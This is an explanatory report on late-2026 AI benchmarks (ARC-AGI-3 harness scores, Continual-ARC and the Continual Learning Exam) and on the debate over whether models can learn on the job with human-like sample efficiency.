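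Whether this was fair depends on what the settings were for. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them and the cost. The foundation now publishes two scores. One comes from a standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other comes from the "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses the memory features each company built for its own model.

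In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to do well on both. The table gives the best scores on private games, in per cent. The June figure is from Karten's *Continual Harness*, and the December figures are from Faisal.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
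| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness but barely vary with the adapter. With the effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and 35.2 per cent with the standard harness. If that setting does turn private reasoning off, keeping the reasoning can't explain the gap, and most of the adapter's benefit must come from its better handling of long histories.

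The harness explains only part of the higher scores, because the models improved as well. With the same kind of settings, Sol had scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, and Astra scored almost 100 per cent on the harder private ones. Astra also took very good notes, inventing a shorthand for each game that recorded in a few symbols where it was, which way it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. When the testers let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols.

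A harness built specially for these games can do even more, but its scores are harder to interpret. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games this way, with no change to its weights. But those games were available to anyone designing a harness, and the team reran the low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

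Of the two official scores, the adapter score seems better for comparing AI with people, because the human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next. The standard harness measures a narrower skill, how well a model can brief a successor that knows only what is in the notes. That skill is useful for an agent on a long job, and even Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest standard score in December 2026, fell almost a fifth short of full marks.

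### Moves, money and time

Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games. It now says that models tend to be all or nothing, and that once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

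People are still much cheaper. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. If people finish 42 per cent of their attempts, as they did on the public games, a completed game costs around $35. Astra was therefore roughly ten times as expensive. The foundation also makes a more extreme comparison, in which the electricity equivalent of a human brain costs 0.067 cents per game. This compares energy alone with a commercial price that also covers chips and buildings, so it is a poor guide to the relative efficiency of people and Astra.

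Much smaller systems can already play fairly well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran a compressed open model on one graphics processor and scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard within a nine-hour limit. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code, and they were not trained on the test games. Because the system was built for the competition, its score is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's, but it suggests that playing these games well does not require the largest models.

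### What the result settles

Astra's result shows that an AI model can enter a game it has never seen, work out the rules and the goal, and win with no more practice in that game than a person needs. This was still an open question in early 2026. Claims that language models can't do this, or can do it only by trying everything, are now wrong.

The foundation stops short of calling Astra a general AI because the games are small, closed and deterministic, meaning that the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Each game also has a definite way to win, which testers have confirmed people can find. Work is often less certain. An employee chasing an unpaid bill, for example, may get a different response from each customer, can't undo a rude letter, and has no guarantee that the debt is recoverable. Goal-setting in ARC-AGI-3 is also limited, since the player has to discover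 what the designer wanted and does not choose among conflicting aims. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reaches a similar verdict, calling Astra "proto-AGI" because it had not shown open-ended invention or reliable ability across the whole of ordinary life.

The foundation's way of measuring learning has two further limits. Counting moves shows how much experience a player needed inside the game, but not how much it had beforehand. By Chollet's definition, a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would deserve less credit for the same score. The foundation made the private games different from the public ones to reduce this advantage, but nobody can tell from a score what was in a model's training. The games also end after a few levels. A player has to remember the first level during the sixth, but nobody checks whether it still has the skill a week later or after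 learning ten other games. A separate test, Continual-ARC, comes closer to examining this.

### Whether the target keeps moving

AI systems took about five years to beat ARC-AGI-1 and less than six months to beat ARC-AGI-3. The foundation has followed each test with a harder one, which raises the question of whether any result would count as success. In April 2026, it presented low scores as proof that general AI had not arrived, but in September it declined to accept a nearly perfect score as proof of general AI.

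These positions are consistent if a general AI must be able to pass the test but a system could pass without being general AI. The foundation also announced its approach in advance. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target", and TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported on launch day that there would be yearly releases up to a fifth version. The foundation's definition of general AI, which follows Chollet's, has stayed the same.

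That is a good answer to the charge of bad faith. The foundation is easier to criticise for what it inferred from the failures. In the spring, it treated scores below 1 per cent as a sign of deep limits in how reasoning models work, although part of the problem was a harness that discarded the models' earlier reasoning. Five months later, a new model of the same broad type had passed. A low score on the next test will need more cautious interpretation, at least until people have tried several harnesses.

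The foundation plans to release the next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test invention, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. The choice of human baseline will matter even more than it did for the games. So far, the series has compared AI with ordinary people, and the foundation has kept only tasks that some of them could do at the first attempt. If the new tasks meet that condition, ARC-AGI-4 will still measure the gap between AI and ordinary people. If they require an unusually inventive person, the standard for general AI will have risen, because most people would fail the test too.

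## Two tests of whether agents keep what they learn

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a model learns a game, but not whether it keeps what it learned. Two tests from late 2026 measure continual learning, which means gaining lasting skill and knowledge from experience after release without losing earlier abilities. Continual-ARC repeatedly brings back the same kinds of puzzle, and the Continual Learning Exam sets sequences of five related work assignments. Agents did poorly on both, but Continual-ARC was run mostly on small models, and it is hard to tell whether the poor results on the Continual Learning Exam come from poor learning or difficult assignments.

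### Where an agent can store experience

An agent can keep what it learns in two places: the notes, examples or programs that its harness saves, and the model's weights. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe both with one formula:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the harness has saved, e for the latest experience, and U for the procedure that turns the old state into the new one. If the weights stay fixed, only s changes.

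An agent can write a note quickly and use it on its next task, without changing its weights. But notes take up room in the context, and the model has to process them again every time. Changes to the weights take up no room in the context, but training takes time and money and can damage other abilities.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a neural network trained on one task and then another could lose its ability to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting because the loss can be severe. It happens because the same weights contribute to many skills, and training on the second task changes whichever weights reduce the errors on that task, without protecting the first. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, which is called replay, if someone has kept those examples. They can also penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier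 tasks, or add new weights for each task.

Agents that keep what they learn in notes can also forget it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it moves from using software tools to financial questions and then to biology. One method repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. It raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40 per cent, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

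### Training a model to do without its notes

On-policy self-distillation is a way of moving a lesson from the context into the weights. Distillation in general trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here the student and the teacher are the same model, and the teacher's advantage is that it can see the context of an earlier session. Suppose that an agent found out in that session that an invoicing program rejects dates written with slashes. Training then goes as follows:

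1. The student attempts an invoice without the session in its context, and writes the date with slashes.
2. The teacher, with the session in its context, reads the student's attempt. At each point it gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Where the student wrote a slash, the teacher strongly favours a hyphen.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
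4. After enough attempts, the student writes hyphens without having seen the session, and the harness can delete it.

"On-policy" means that the student trains on its own attempts, so the corrections apply to situations that it actually gets into. The usual measure of the gap between student and teacher at each point is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) ÷ q(v))

The sum is over every possible next piece of text v, where p is the student's probability for v and q is the teacher's. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the student gives the slash 90 per cent and the hyphen 10, and the teacher gives the reverse, D is 1.76.

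The method is attractive because it needs no stronger model and no worked answers from people, but its results so far are mixed. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tried a version in which the teacher saw a successful attempt at the same task, or feedback if no successful attempt was available. The student's average success fell slightly, from 28.8 to 27.1 per cent, and on database tasks it became less likely to look at the data before answering. They suggest that a teacher that has already seen a solution has little reason to explore, so the student may learn to skip steps it still needs. This seems a serious weakness, because the method depends on giving the teacher information that the student lacks.

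A related form of self-distillation did better in the comparison of eight methods. Its teacher was the model as it was before each new subject, which discouraged large changes. It was the only method to finish all three subjects at or above its starting scores.

### How Continual-ARC works

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) builds its main test from the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. It uses 25 rules, with eight program-generated grids for each. The learner meets these 200 puzzles in a fixed order, with about four rules in play at a time. A rule may come back after a few puzzles or after more than a hundred. Each puzzle has a label that identifies its rule, but the grid is always new, so the learner can't reuse an old answer.

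The learner starts each puzzle with only the label and the grid. It can request a demonstration, which is a solved example of the same rule and uses one point. It can also submit an answer, but it is told only whether the answer is right, and a wrong answer uses one point. It is allowed up to eight demonstrations and eight wrong answers, so its budget is 16 points. Failing the puzzle counts as using all 16. A learner that requests two demonstrations and makes one mistake uses 3 points, or 19 per cent of the budget. A learner that remembers the rule can answer straight away without using any points.

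A low cost does not by itself show learning, because a clever model may need few demonstrations every time. Lenton and colleagues therefore run each learner twice, once normally and once with its memory wiped before every puzzle. The share learned is:

L = (U₀ − U) ÷ (U₀ − U\*)

U is the average share of the budget that the learner uses, and U₀ is the share it uses when wiped. U\* is the share it would use with perfect memory, using the usual amount the first time it met each rule and nothing afterwards. Suppose the wiped learner uses 40 per cent of the budget on every puzzle. With perfect memory it would use that much on only one visit in eight, so U\* is 5 per cent. If it actually uses 26 per cent, L is (40 − 26) ÷ (40 − 5), or 0.4. A learner that keeps nothing scores 0, and one that does worse with its memory than without it scores below 0.

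After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues freeze the learner and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. The seen test measures memory, using new grids for the 25 familiar rules. The unseen test uses 100 new rules to measure whether experience has made the learner better at such puzzles in general. The score on each test is the percentage by which the experienced learner's cost is lower than the wiped learner's. The old and new rules share many basic operations, so good notes could in principle have helped on both tests.

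### Savings on familiar and unfamiliar rules

The table shows the percentage savings for two models in the same harness. Qwen3.5-9B is a small open model with 9 billion weights. GPT-6 Luna is an inexpensive commercial model from OpenAI, tested at high reasoning effort.

| What the learner kept | Qwen, seen | Qwen, unseen | Luna, seen | Luna, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, with the harness's usual instructions | −1 | −1 | −5 | 6 |
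| Notes, with expert instructions | 3 | −1 | 72 | 5 |
| The demonstrations it had bought | 37 | −1 | 51 | −1 |
| One tested program per rule | 65 | 3 | 73 | −2 |
| Changes to the weights | 57 | 29 | – | – |

Figures between −5 and 6 are indistinguishable from chance. The harness's ordinary notes did worse than replaying old demonstrations, which involves no understanding of the rule. Stored programs worked very well for familiar rules but didn't help with new ones. A third model, GLM-5.3 Flash, saved about 8 per cent on new rules with ordinary notes, a small gain that showed up only after many repeated tests.

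Changing the weights was the only method that helped much with new rules, and Qwen needed a stronger model, GLM, to do it. GLM read a page of expert advice and supplied the reply it would have given at each point in Qwen's games. Training then adjusted a small set of added weights to move Qwen's replies closer to GLM's. When Qwen learned from two users at once, with 50 rules instead of 25, the saving on new rules rose from 29 to 40 per cent. Lenton and colleagues found no measurable forgetting, but each round of training could draw on all the earlier games, which might not be possible for a model with years of experience.

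Part of the 29 per cent came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen abandoned about two thirds of its test puzzles because it failed to write an action the software could read. It solved 13 to 26 of the 100 new puzzles, depending on the run. It solved 22 to 33 after reading the page of advice, and 47 to 52 after training. Without the harness, untrained Qwen solved about 31, so training did more than fix a formatting problem or pass on the advice.

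The result is good evidence that weights can hold a general skill that notes failed to capture, but much weaker evidence that a model can acquire such a skill from its own experience. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which stalled after a few early wins, and self-distillation with GLM's suggested move in the context. During self-distillation, Qwen often treated the suggestion as a move it had already made, and it ended up playing worse than before.

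### Why GPT-6 Luna's notes failed

Lenton and colleagues ran Luna in three harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort. With the usual instructions, no combination measurably reduced the cost on either test, mostly for mundane reasons. The harness in the table keeps a note for later sessions only if the agent marks it as global, and Luna never did so in 600 sessions. Another harness saved general advice on how to approach puzzles, but this did not reduce the cost. The third has a routine for moving useful memories to permanent storage, but it never moved any.

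Luna did far better when explicitly told to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, store it and reuse it. It then saved between 62 and 72 per cent on familiar rules at high effort, depending on the harness. Luna could use good notes, but it did not write them on its own, and the harness's instructions did not lead it to. GLM wrote down every rule, but its harness showed only six notes at a time and selected them before the puzzle appeared. The relevant note was shown for 40 of the 154 puzzles where it could have helped, and GLM solved all 40.

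These look like faults that better software could fix. The lack of progress on new rules is harder to attribute to such faults, because it persisted even with the expert instructions. Nobody has tested whether changing Luna's weights would help, because OpenAI does not release them.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the best models of December 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 98.5 per cent of a sample of these puzzles after seeing three demonstrations, so a model of that strength has little left to learn from the main test. Lenton and colleagues have also built harder versions from ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. On the ARC-AGI-2 version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much stronger open model than Qwen3.5-9B, saved 92 per cent on familiar rules by storing programs, but nothing on new rules. Keeping ordinary notes produced no measurable saving on either.

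### Five assignments in a row

The Continual Learning Exam, from October 2026, is closer to ordinary work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 jobs in fields such as finance, law, engineering and health care. Each task is a sequence of five assignments, or levels, within the same job. The agent works with real files and imitation versions of programs such as email and Slack, and its changes carry over from one level to the next.

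In one sequence, the agent joins a team whose chips use an old version of an open-source processor design. It first compares the old design with the latest one and lists the bug fixes that matter, then uses that list to find out why a counter on the chip gives wrong readings. At the third level it adapts the fixes to the old design and repeats its earlier tests, and at the fourth it checks the result for security problems. Finally, it writes a notice to customers about the faults in two chips already on sale, one of which uses an even older design.

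A grading agent marks each level against a checklist that averages 27 items, and an agent that misses one item fails the level. Failing a level ends the sequence, and the remaining levels also count as failed. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and harness, keeping the weights fixed and letting each harness carry its notes from one task to the next. In one run, the agent had a single attempt at each level. In a second, an agent that failed a level learned which part of the checklist it had missed and could revise its work once. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

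| Model and harness | Levels passed, one attempt | Levels passed, with revision | Sequences finished, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 |
| GLM 5.3, Hermes-Agent | 22.5 | 24.0 | 5.0 |
| GLM 5.3, OpenClaw | 6.2 | 11.5 | 2.5 |

Across all 17 combinations, feedback and revision added a median of 5.3 percentage points. The choice of harness often mattered more. With revision, the six models that ran in both harnesses passed an average of 28.2 per cent of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8 per cent in OpenClaw. Newer models were not always better, as Gemini 3.8 Flash scored lower than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

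### Whether the exam measures learning

An agent can score low on this exam without any failure to learn. An agent that kept nothing and had a 75 per cent chance of passing each level it reached would finish 24 per cent of the sequences and pass 46 per cent of the levels, almost exactly matching Opus 5's results. Small error rates also add up over a checklist, as they do over a long job. If an agent gets each item right 99 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it passes a 27-item level only 76 per cent of the time. The grader adds some error too, as it agreed with human markers on 96.9 per cent of items.

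Agents that reached the later levels passed them at higher rates than the earlier ones. With revision, the median chance of passing the second level after the first was 55 per cent, rising to 80 per cent for the fifth after the fourth. The rise could come from learning, but it could also come from agents reaching the fifth level mainly on tasks that suit them. Zhao and colleagues caution that the figures mix the two effects. The gain from revision is just as ambiguous, because a second attempt would raise the pass rate a little even without feedback.

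Continual-ARC deals with this problem by rerunning the learner after wiping its memory. Zhao and colleagues say that a similar comparison, with memory reset before each task, would show how much the retained knowledge contributed. Until someone runs that comparison, the exam is a demanding test of connected professional work but only an indirect test of learning.

Neither test has a human baseline. Professionals wrote and reviewed the exam's assignments, but Zhao and colleagues report no score for a person working through the sequences under the same rules. A competent accountant or engineer might well miss one item in 27, so a human score of 100 per cent seems unlikely. Without a human score for comparison, the 47.7 per cent result does not show how far agents are from people.

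### When notes are enough

Some researchers think that a model with fixed weights and a good external memory can learn all it needs on the job. The best evidence for this is *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), by Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, who work for a company that makes such a memory. They tested an agent on 97 customer-service tasks at an imaginary bank, where it had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents. The agent attempted each task four times, with some variation in what the simulated customer said. After a failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule for that situation.

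Averaged over the four rounds, Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4 per cent without the memory to 17.0 per cent with it, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. When Mistral found out only whether it had succeeded, it reached 10.3 per cent. The models could also use each other's notes. Mistral reached 28.9 per cent by reading Sonnet's, and Sonnet improved by reading Mistral's. This is an advantage over training, because a company that replaces its model can keep the notes but would lose any changes to the old model's weights.

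The study mostly shows that notes help when the same task returns and someone has supplied the answer. By the end of the first round, the memory held lessons from dozens of other tasks, but both models succeeded about as often in that round as they did without a memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, each of which depends on its own rule. Even so, the results match those from Continual-ARC, where agents improved a lot on what they had met before and little on anything new.

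Mirtaheri and colleagues found a case where stored experience does help with new tasks. They gave Qwen3.5-9B 109 tasks in a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. Each task appeared once per run, and they scored the model's attempt before it could learn from the task. Average success was 28.8 per cent with no learning, 37.0 per cent when reinforcement learning changed the weights, and 49.4 per cent when the context contained earlier successful attempts. Using both methods gave 51.6 per cent.

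Qwen is the same small model that gained nothing from notes in Continual-ARC. One likely reason it gained here is that tasks in a single setting share facts, such as where a piece of code is or how an app's commands work, which a model can look up in its context. Qwen almost stopped reading the apps' documentation once it had earlier attempts to consult. ARC puzzles with different rules share few such facts. Mirtaheri and colleagues also gave Qwen whole earlier attempts, so it didn't have to decide what to write down.

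With the stored attempts, Qwen skipped checks as well as searches, and on the database tasks it increasingly submitted answers without looking at the data. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking and kept the shorter searches. This suggests keeping facts about a workplace in the context and using training to build good working habits into the weights.

Agents also have difficulty with facts that change. In the comparison of eight methods, rewriting the model's instructions was the best way to teach it recent changes on Wikipedia, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 out of 1. Reinforcement learning taught it some of the changes without that loss. Self-distillation did badly and halved the score on unchanged facts. But when the model had to predict share prices from company reports, where any one report is weak evidence of the outcome, self-distillation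 gave some of the best predictions for later years. Reinforcement learning and rewritten instructions made those predictions worse.

Longer contexts would let an agent keep more of its experience unedited, with less need to choose what to save. But the examples used to train Qwen in Continual-ARC totaled 162 times the length of its context, and they covered only 200 puzzles. Lenton and colleagues also tried keeping a single conversation going for the whole series, and two of the three harnesses got worse as the conversation grew, apparently because of how they compressed the history. Better compression may fix that. For work within one company's systems, good notes and a long context could plausibly provide most of what an agent needs.

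The case for changing the weights is strongest for skills that apply to new kinds of work, but the evidence for it depends on a weak model copying a stronger one. The most capable models have no stronger model to copy, so they would have to learn from their own attempts, by reinforcement learning or self-distillation. In these experiments, both methods were either less effective than context or unreliable.

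## The argument that AI needs too much data to learn

A person can often learn a new task from a few attempts, but a model may need thousands. Training therefore seems to have very low sample efficiency, which is the amount of skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the show, argues that this inefficiency may prevent current methods from teaching models many kinds of work.

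### Patel's argument

As Patel describes it, AI companies are betting that reinforcement learning on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general problem-solver. He doubts that this will be enough, for these reasons:

1. Reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts at a task, because a model learns very little from each one.
2. Many valuable skills allow few attempts. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times, with small changes, to see which speech won it.
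3. Feedback on those skills is slow and ambiguous. A new firm may take years to succeed or fail, and the outcome does not show which decisions caused it.
4. Skill at repeatable tasks may not carry over to unrepeatable ones.
5. A model would therefore have to learn such skills on the job, from the little experience it gets there, and training is too inefficient for that.

Most of the disagreement is about whether skills carry over, which Patel calls an open empirical question. He asks whether a model trained endlessly on checkable tasks could have advised Lyndon Johnson better than his own judgement did in the 1948 Senate race in Texas, or built SpaceX starting with $100 million in 2002. His evidence that it could not is weak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that models may get worse when their contexts are longer than the ones they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint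 that training on short tasks does not prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because an agent with good notes can work on a long project in a short context.

To some extent, the argument also counts against people. Johnson did not get thousands of attempts at a Senate race either. Having few attempts is a problem only for a learner that is bad at using related experience. Johnson had to rely on what he had learned from earlier campaigns, other politicians and reading, and pretraining gives a model much of the reading.

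### Tasks that a model can practise in bulk

Patel's most useful idea is to distinguish tasks that a program can check from tasks that a model can practise in bulk, which he calls "grindable". To practise in bulk, a model needs a simulator that it can restart at will and that always responds the same way. Software provides this, because a developer can make a thousand identical copies of a program with a missing feature and set an agent to work on each. The table applies the distinction to four tasks, the last of which is not Patel's.

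| Task | Is there a quick, reliable check? | Can a model practise it in bulk? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | Yes, software tests | Yes |
| Ordering an item from a live shopping site | Yes, the order went through | No, the shop blocks automated customers |
| Winning an election | No, the result takes months | No |
| Writing a funny story | No, readers disagree | Yes |

The shopping task is an example of computer use, operating ordinary programs and websites as a person does. Patel was puzzled that models had improved at this much more slowly than at programming, even though both are easy to check. His explanation is that a thousand agents can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page. Developers could build imitations of Amazon, Gmail and Slack, but this took a lot of labour when he wrote. He expected computer use to improve quickly once AI could build the imitations itself.

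Results from late 2026 only partly support this example. Agents still failed most levels of the Continual Learning Exam, which uses imitation programs, but its strict marking makes it a poor measure of how well they operate software. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more direct evidence against Patel's argument. Within a few moves, Astra worked out what unfamiliar keys and clicks did, without having practised those games in bulk. The games are much simpler than a shopping site, but the result makes it hard to argue that a model will struggle with any interface it has not practised on.

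Patel suggests that progress may also be slow because pretraining includes far less good visual material than text, and because an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, the small pieces of text or image that models process. Practice on imitation websites would add visual experience as well as repetition, so even a large improvement would not show which cause mattered more.

### Words heard and tokens read

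The usual evidence for poor sample efficiency is a comparison between a child's experience of language and a model's. The child's side requires an assumption, because households differ a lot. Suppose that a child hears 15,000 words a day until the age of 18:

15,000 × 365 × 18 ≈ 99 million words

Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the usual rate of about three words per four tokens, that is 11 trillion words, or 114,000 times as many as the child heard. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, refer to hundreds of trillions of tokens for today's largest models. The table shows how much the ratio depends on what is counted.

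| Assumptions | Person, by age 18 | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 words a day; Llama 3 | 99 million words | 11 trillion words | 114,000 |
| 30,000 words a day; Llama 3 | 197 million words | 11 trillion words | 57,000 |
| 15,000 words a day; a model trained on 200 trillion tokens | 99 million words | 150 trillion words | 1.5 million |
| 14 waking hours a day, counted as video; Llama 3 | 92 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 160 |

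Patel's figure, that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, is within this range. But the ratios compare only quantities of data, and sample efficiency also depends on how much each learner gets from the data. A model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of medicine, which no 18-year-old does. Developers also use more text than they need. Patel and Han report that leading models train on up to 100 times as much data as would make the best use of the training computation, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. A larger model could reach the same level with less text.

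A common reply, reflected in the last row of the table, is that word counts leave out what children see. Counting sight shrinks the gap by a factor of about 700. Children learn a lot by watching. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites experiments in which six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones. By nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost the ability with monkeys. But sight can't be the whole explanation, because people who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, from far less data than the last row allows.

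Evolution is also part of the reason people can learn from less data than models. A child's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a model starts from random weights. However, the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes and Llama 3's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so evolution cannot have stored anything like a trained model's knowledge. It could have supplied a good starting structure and good rules for learning. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, people deserve less credit for learning quickly because they start with this help. But that matters little to an employer who needs a worker that can learn from a week's experience.

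### Learning as children do

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the underlying problem is generalisation, the ability to apply what was learned to new cases. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ilya Sutskever*), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "very fundamental". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he also predicted that scaling models up another 100 times would help but not transform what they can do.

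If Sutskever is right, each new skill needs its own supply of training tasks, which is consistent with how much companies spend on them. But his claim predates the main evidence against it. In 2026, models proved theorems that had defeated specialists and learned games that nobody had explained to them, and they could not have done either by repeating training examples. The gap he described has clearly narrowed, at least within a single session. His prediction about scale is harder to judge, because the newer models combined more computation with better methods.

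Dupoux, a cognitive scientist, and LeCun and Malik, two AI researchers, attribute the gap to how developers organise learning. In their example, a toddler with a new toy chooses from moment to moment how to learn about it, whether by banging it about at random, copying another child, following an adult's instructions or pausing to imagine what it could do. Engineers make such choices for a model when they collect and filter the data, decide which kind of training comes next and design the rewards, so most of the learning process takes place outside the model.

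Dupoux and colleagues propose to put these choices inside the system, which would have three parts:

- **System A** learns by observation, as pretraining does. It copes well with large amounts of data, but it can't decide what to look at next and finds it hard to tell causes from coincidences.
- **System B** learns by acting and seeing the results, as reinforcement learning does. It can discover new solutions, but it needs many attempts and a clear reward.
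- **System M** controls the other two, deciding when to watch, when to act and which data to learn from.

Systems A and B could each make up for weaknesses in the other. If System A has already learned to summarise a scene as a few objects and their positions, System B has far fewer possibilities to try. They cite CURL, an earlier program that first learned compact descriptions of the screen in Atari video games, then learned to play from the raw pixels about as well as a program that received the game's state directly. To build System M, they suggest a process modelled on evolution, in which an outer search adjusts the controller and the starting state of the other two systems according to how well those systems then learn.

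Their account of the problem is more convincing than their proposed solution, which they describe as a high-level roadmap. An outer search that runs many lifetimes of learning could itself need enormous amounts of simulated experience. They also write that models learn "essentially *nothing*" once in use. This is true of the weights, but too strong as a description of behaviour, because models could already learn from their contexts in March 2026.

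### Who pays for the training

Some of Patel's critics accept that training is wasteful but say it doesn't matter, because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, whereas every human accountant has to learn bookkeeping separately. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) accepts this argument for common tools such as web browsers, but objects that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one workplace.

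Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether each dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agrees, but says that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist has a hundred other small tasks that change from day to day. Building a separate training process for each task would cost more than it saved.

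One of the coding tool Cursor's models keeps updating its weights by predicting which suggested edits programmers will accept, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The updates are the same for all users. Patel knows of no product that updates its weights to learn different things for different users, because one user's sessions contain too little data. This limits what a model can learn by changing its weights, but the biologist's model may not need new weights. If it can learn to recognise macrophages from a dozen labelled pictures in its context, nobody has to build a training process.

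### How much a model stores per token

Patel accepts that models learn quickly in context. To show the contrast with training, he estimates how much Llama 3 70B stores for each token. Its weights are 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens:

70 billion × 16 ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token

When the model reads a token in its context, it stores the results of its calculations so that it does not have to repeat them. This store, called the key-value cache, grows by 320 kilobytes per token:

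320 × 1,024 × 8 ≈ 2.6 million bits per token

Dividing 2.6 million by 0.075 gives about 35 million.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result measures storage space, and most of the space in the cache is redundant. Anyone with the text and the weights can recompute the whole cache, so it can't contain more information about the text than the text does. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to specify one. Counting 17 bits per token instead of 2.6 million reduces the ratio from 35 million to about 230. Doubling the number of training tokens would also double the ratio, even if the model learned from each token in the same way.

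The cache figure is better evidence for Patel's other point, that a context long enough to hold a career's experience would take up too much memory. A million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. Patel says that new employees often take six months to become worth their pay. Recorded as video, six months of 40-hour weeks is about a billion tokens, which would need 330 terabytes. Newer designs store much less per token, and a written record would be far shorter than a video, so the argument does not rule out other ways of keeping experience.

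Notes are the obvious alternative, but Patel doubts that they can teach a skill. He imagines teaching the saxophone by having one student try it, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to another student who has never played. Continual-ARC's results partly support him, since notes hardly helped agents with new rules. He would rather train the skill into the model's weights by on-policy self-distillation, but that has had mixed results so far.

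### Practice in a self-built simulation

A learner with little real experience could also practise in simulation. EfficientZero learned a model of each Atari game as it played, and used that model to try out dozens of continuations before every real move. Patel estimates that after two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person who had played for the same time. By that estimate, it was at least as sample-efficient as a human beginner in real play, although it needed far more play if the simulated games count.

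Patel suggests that future models could do the same with work, and calls this "dreaming". After a session with a user, the model would build a simulation of what it had seen, practise in it at great length and update its weights. This would replace scarce experience with computation, which companies can buy. He considers the idea speculative because a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game.

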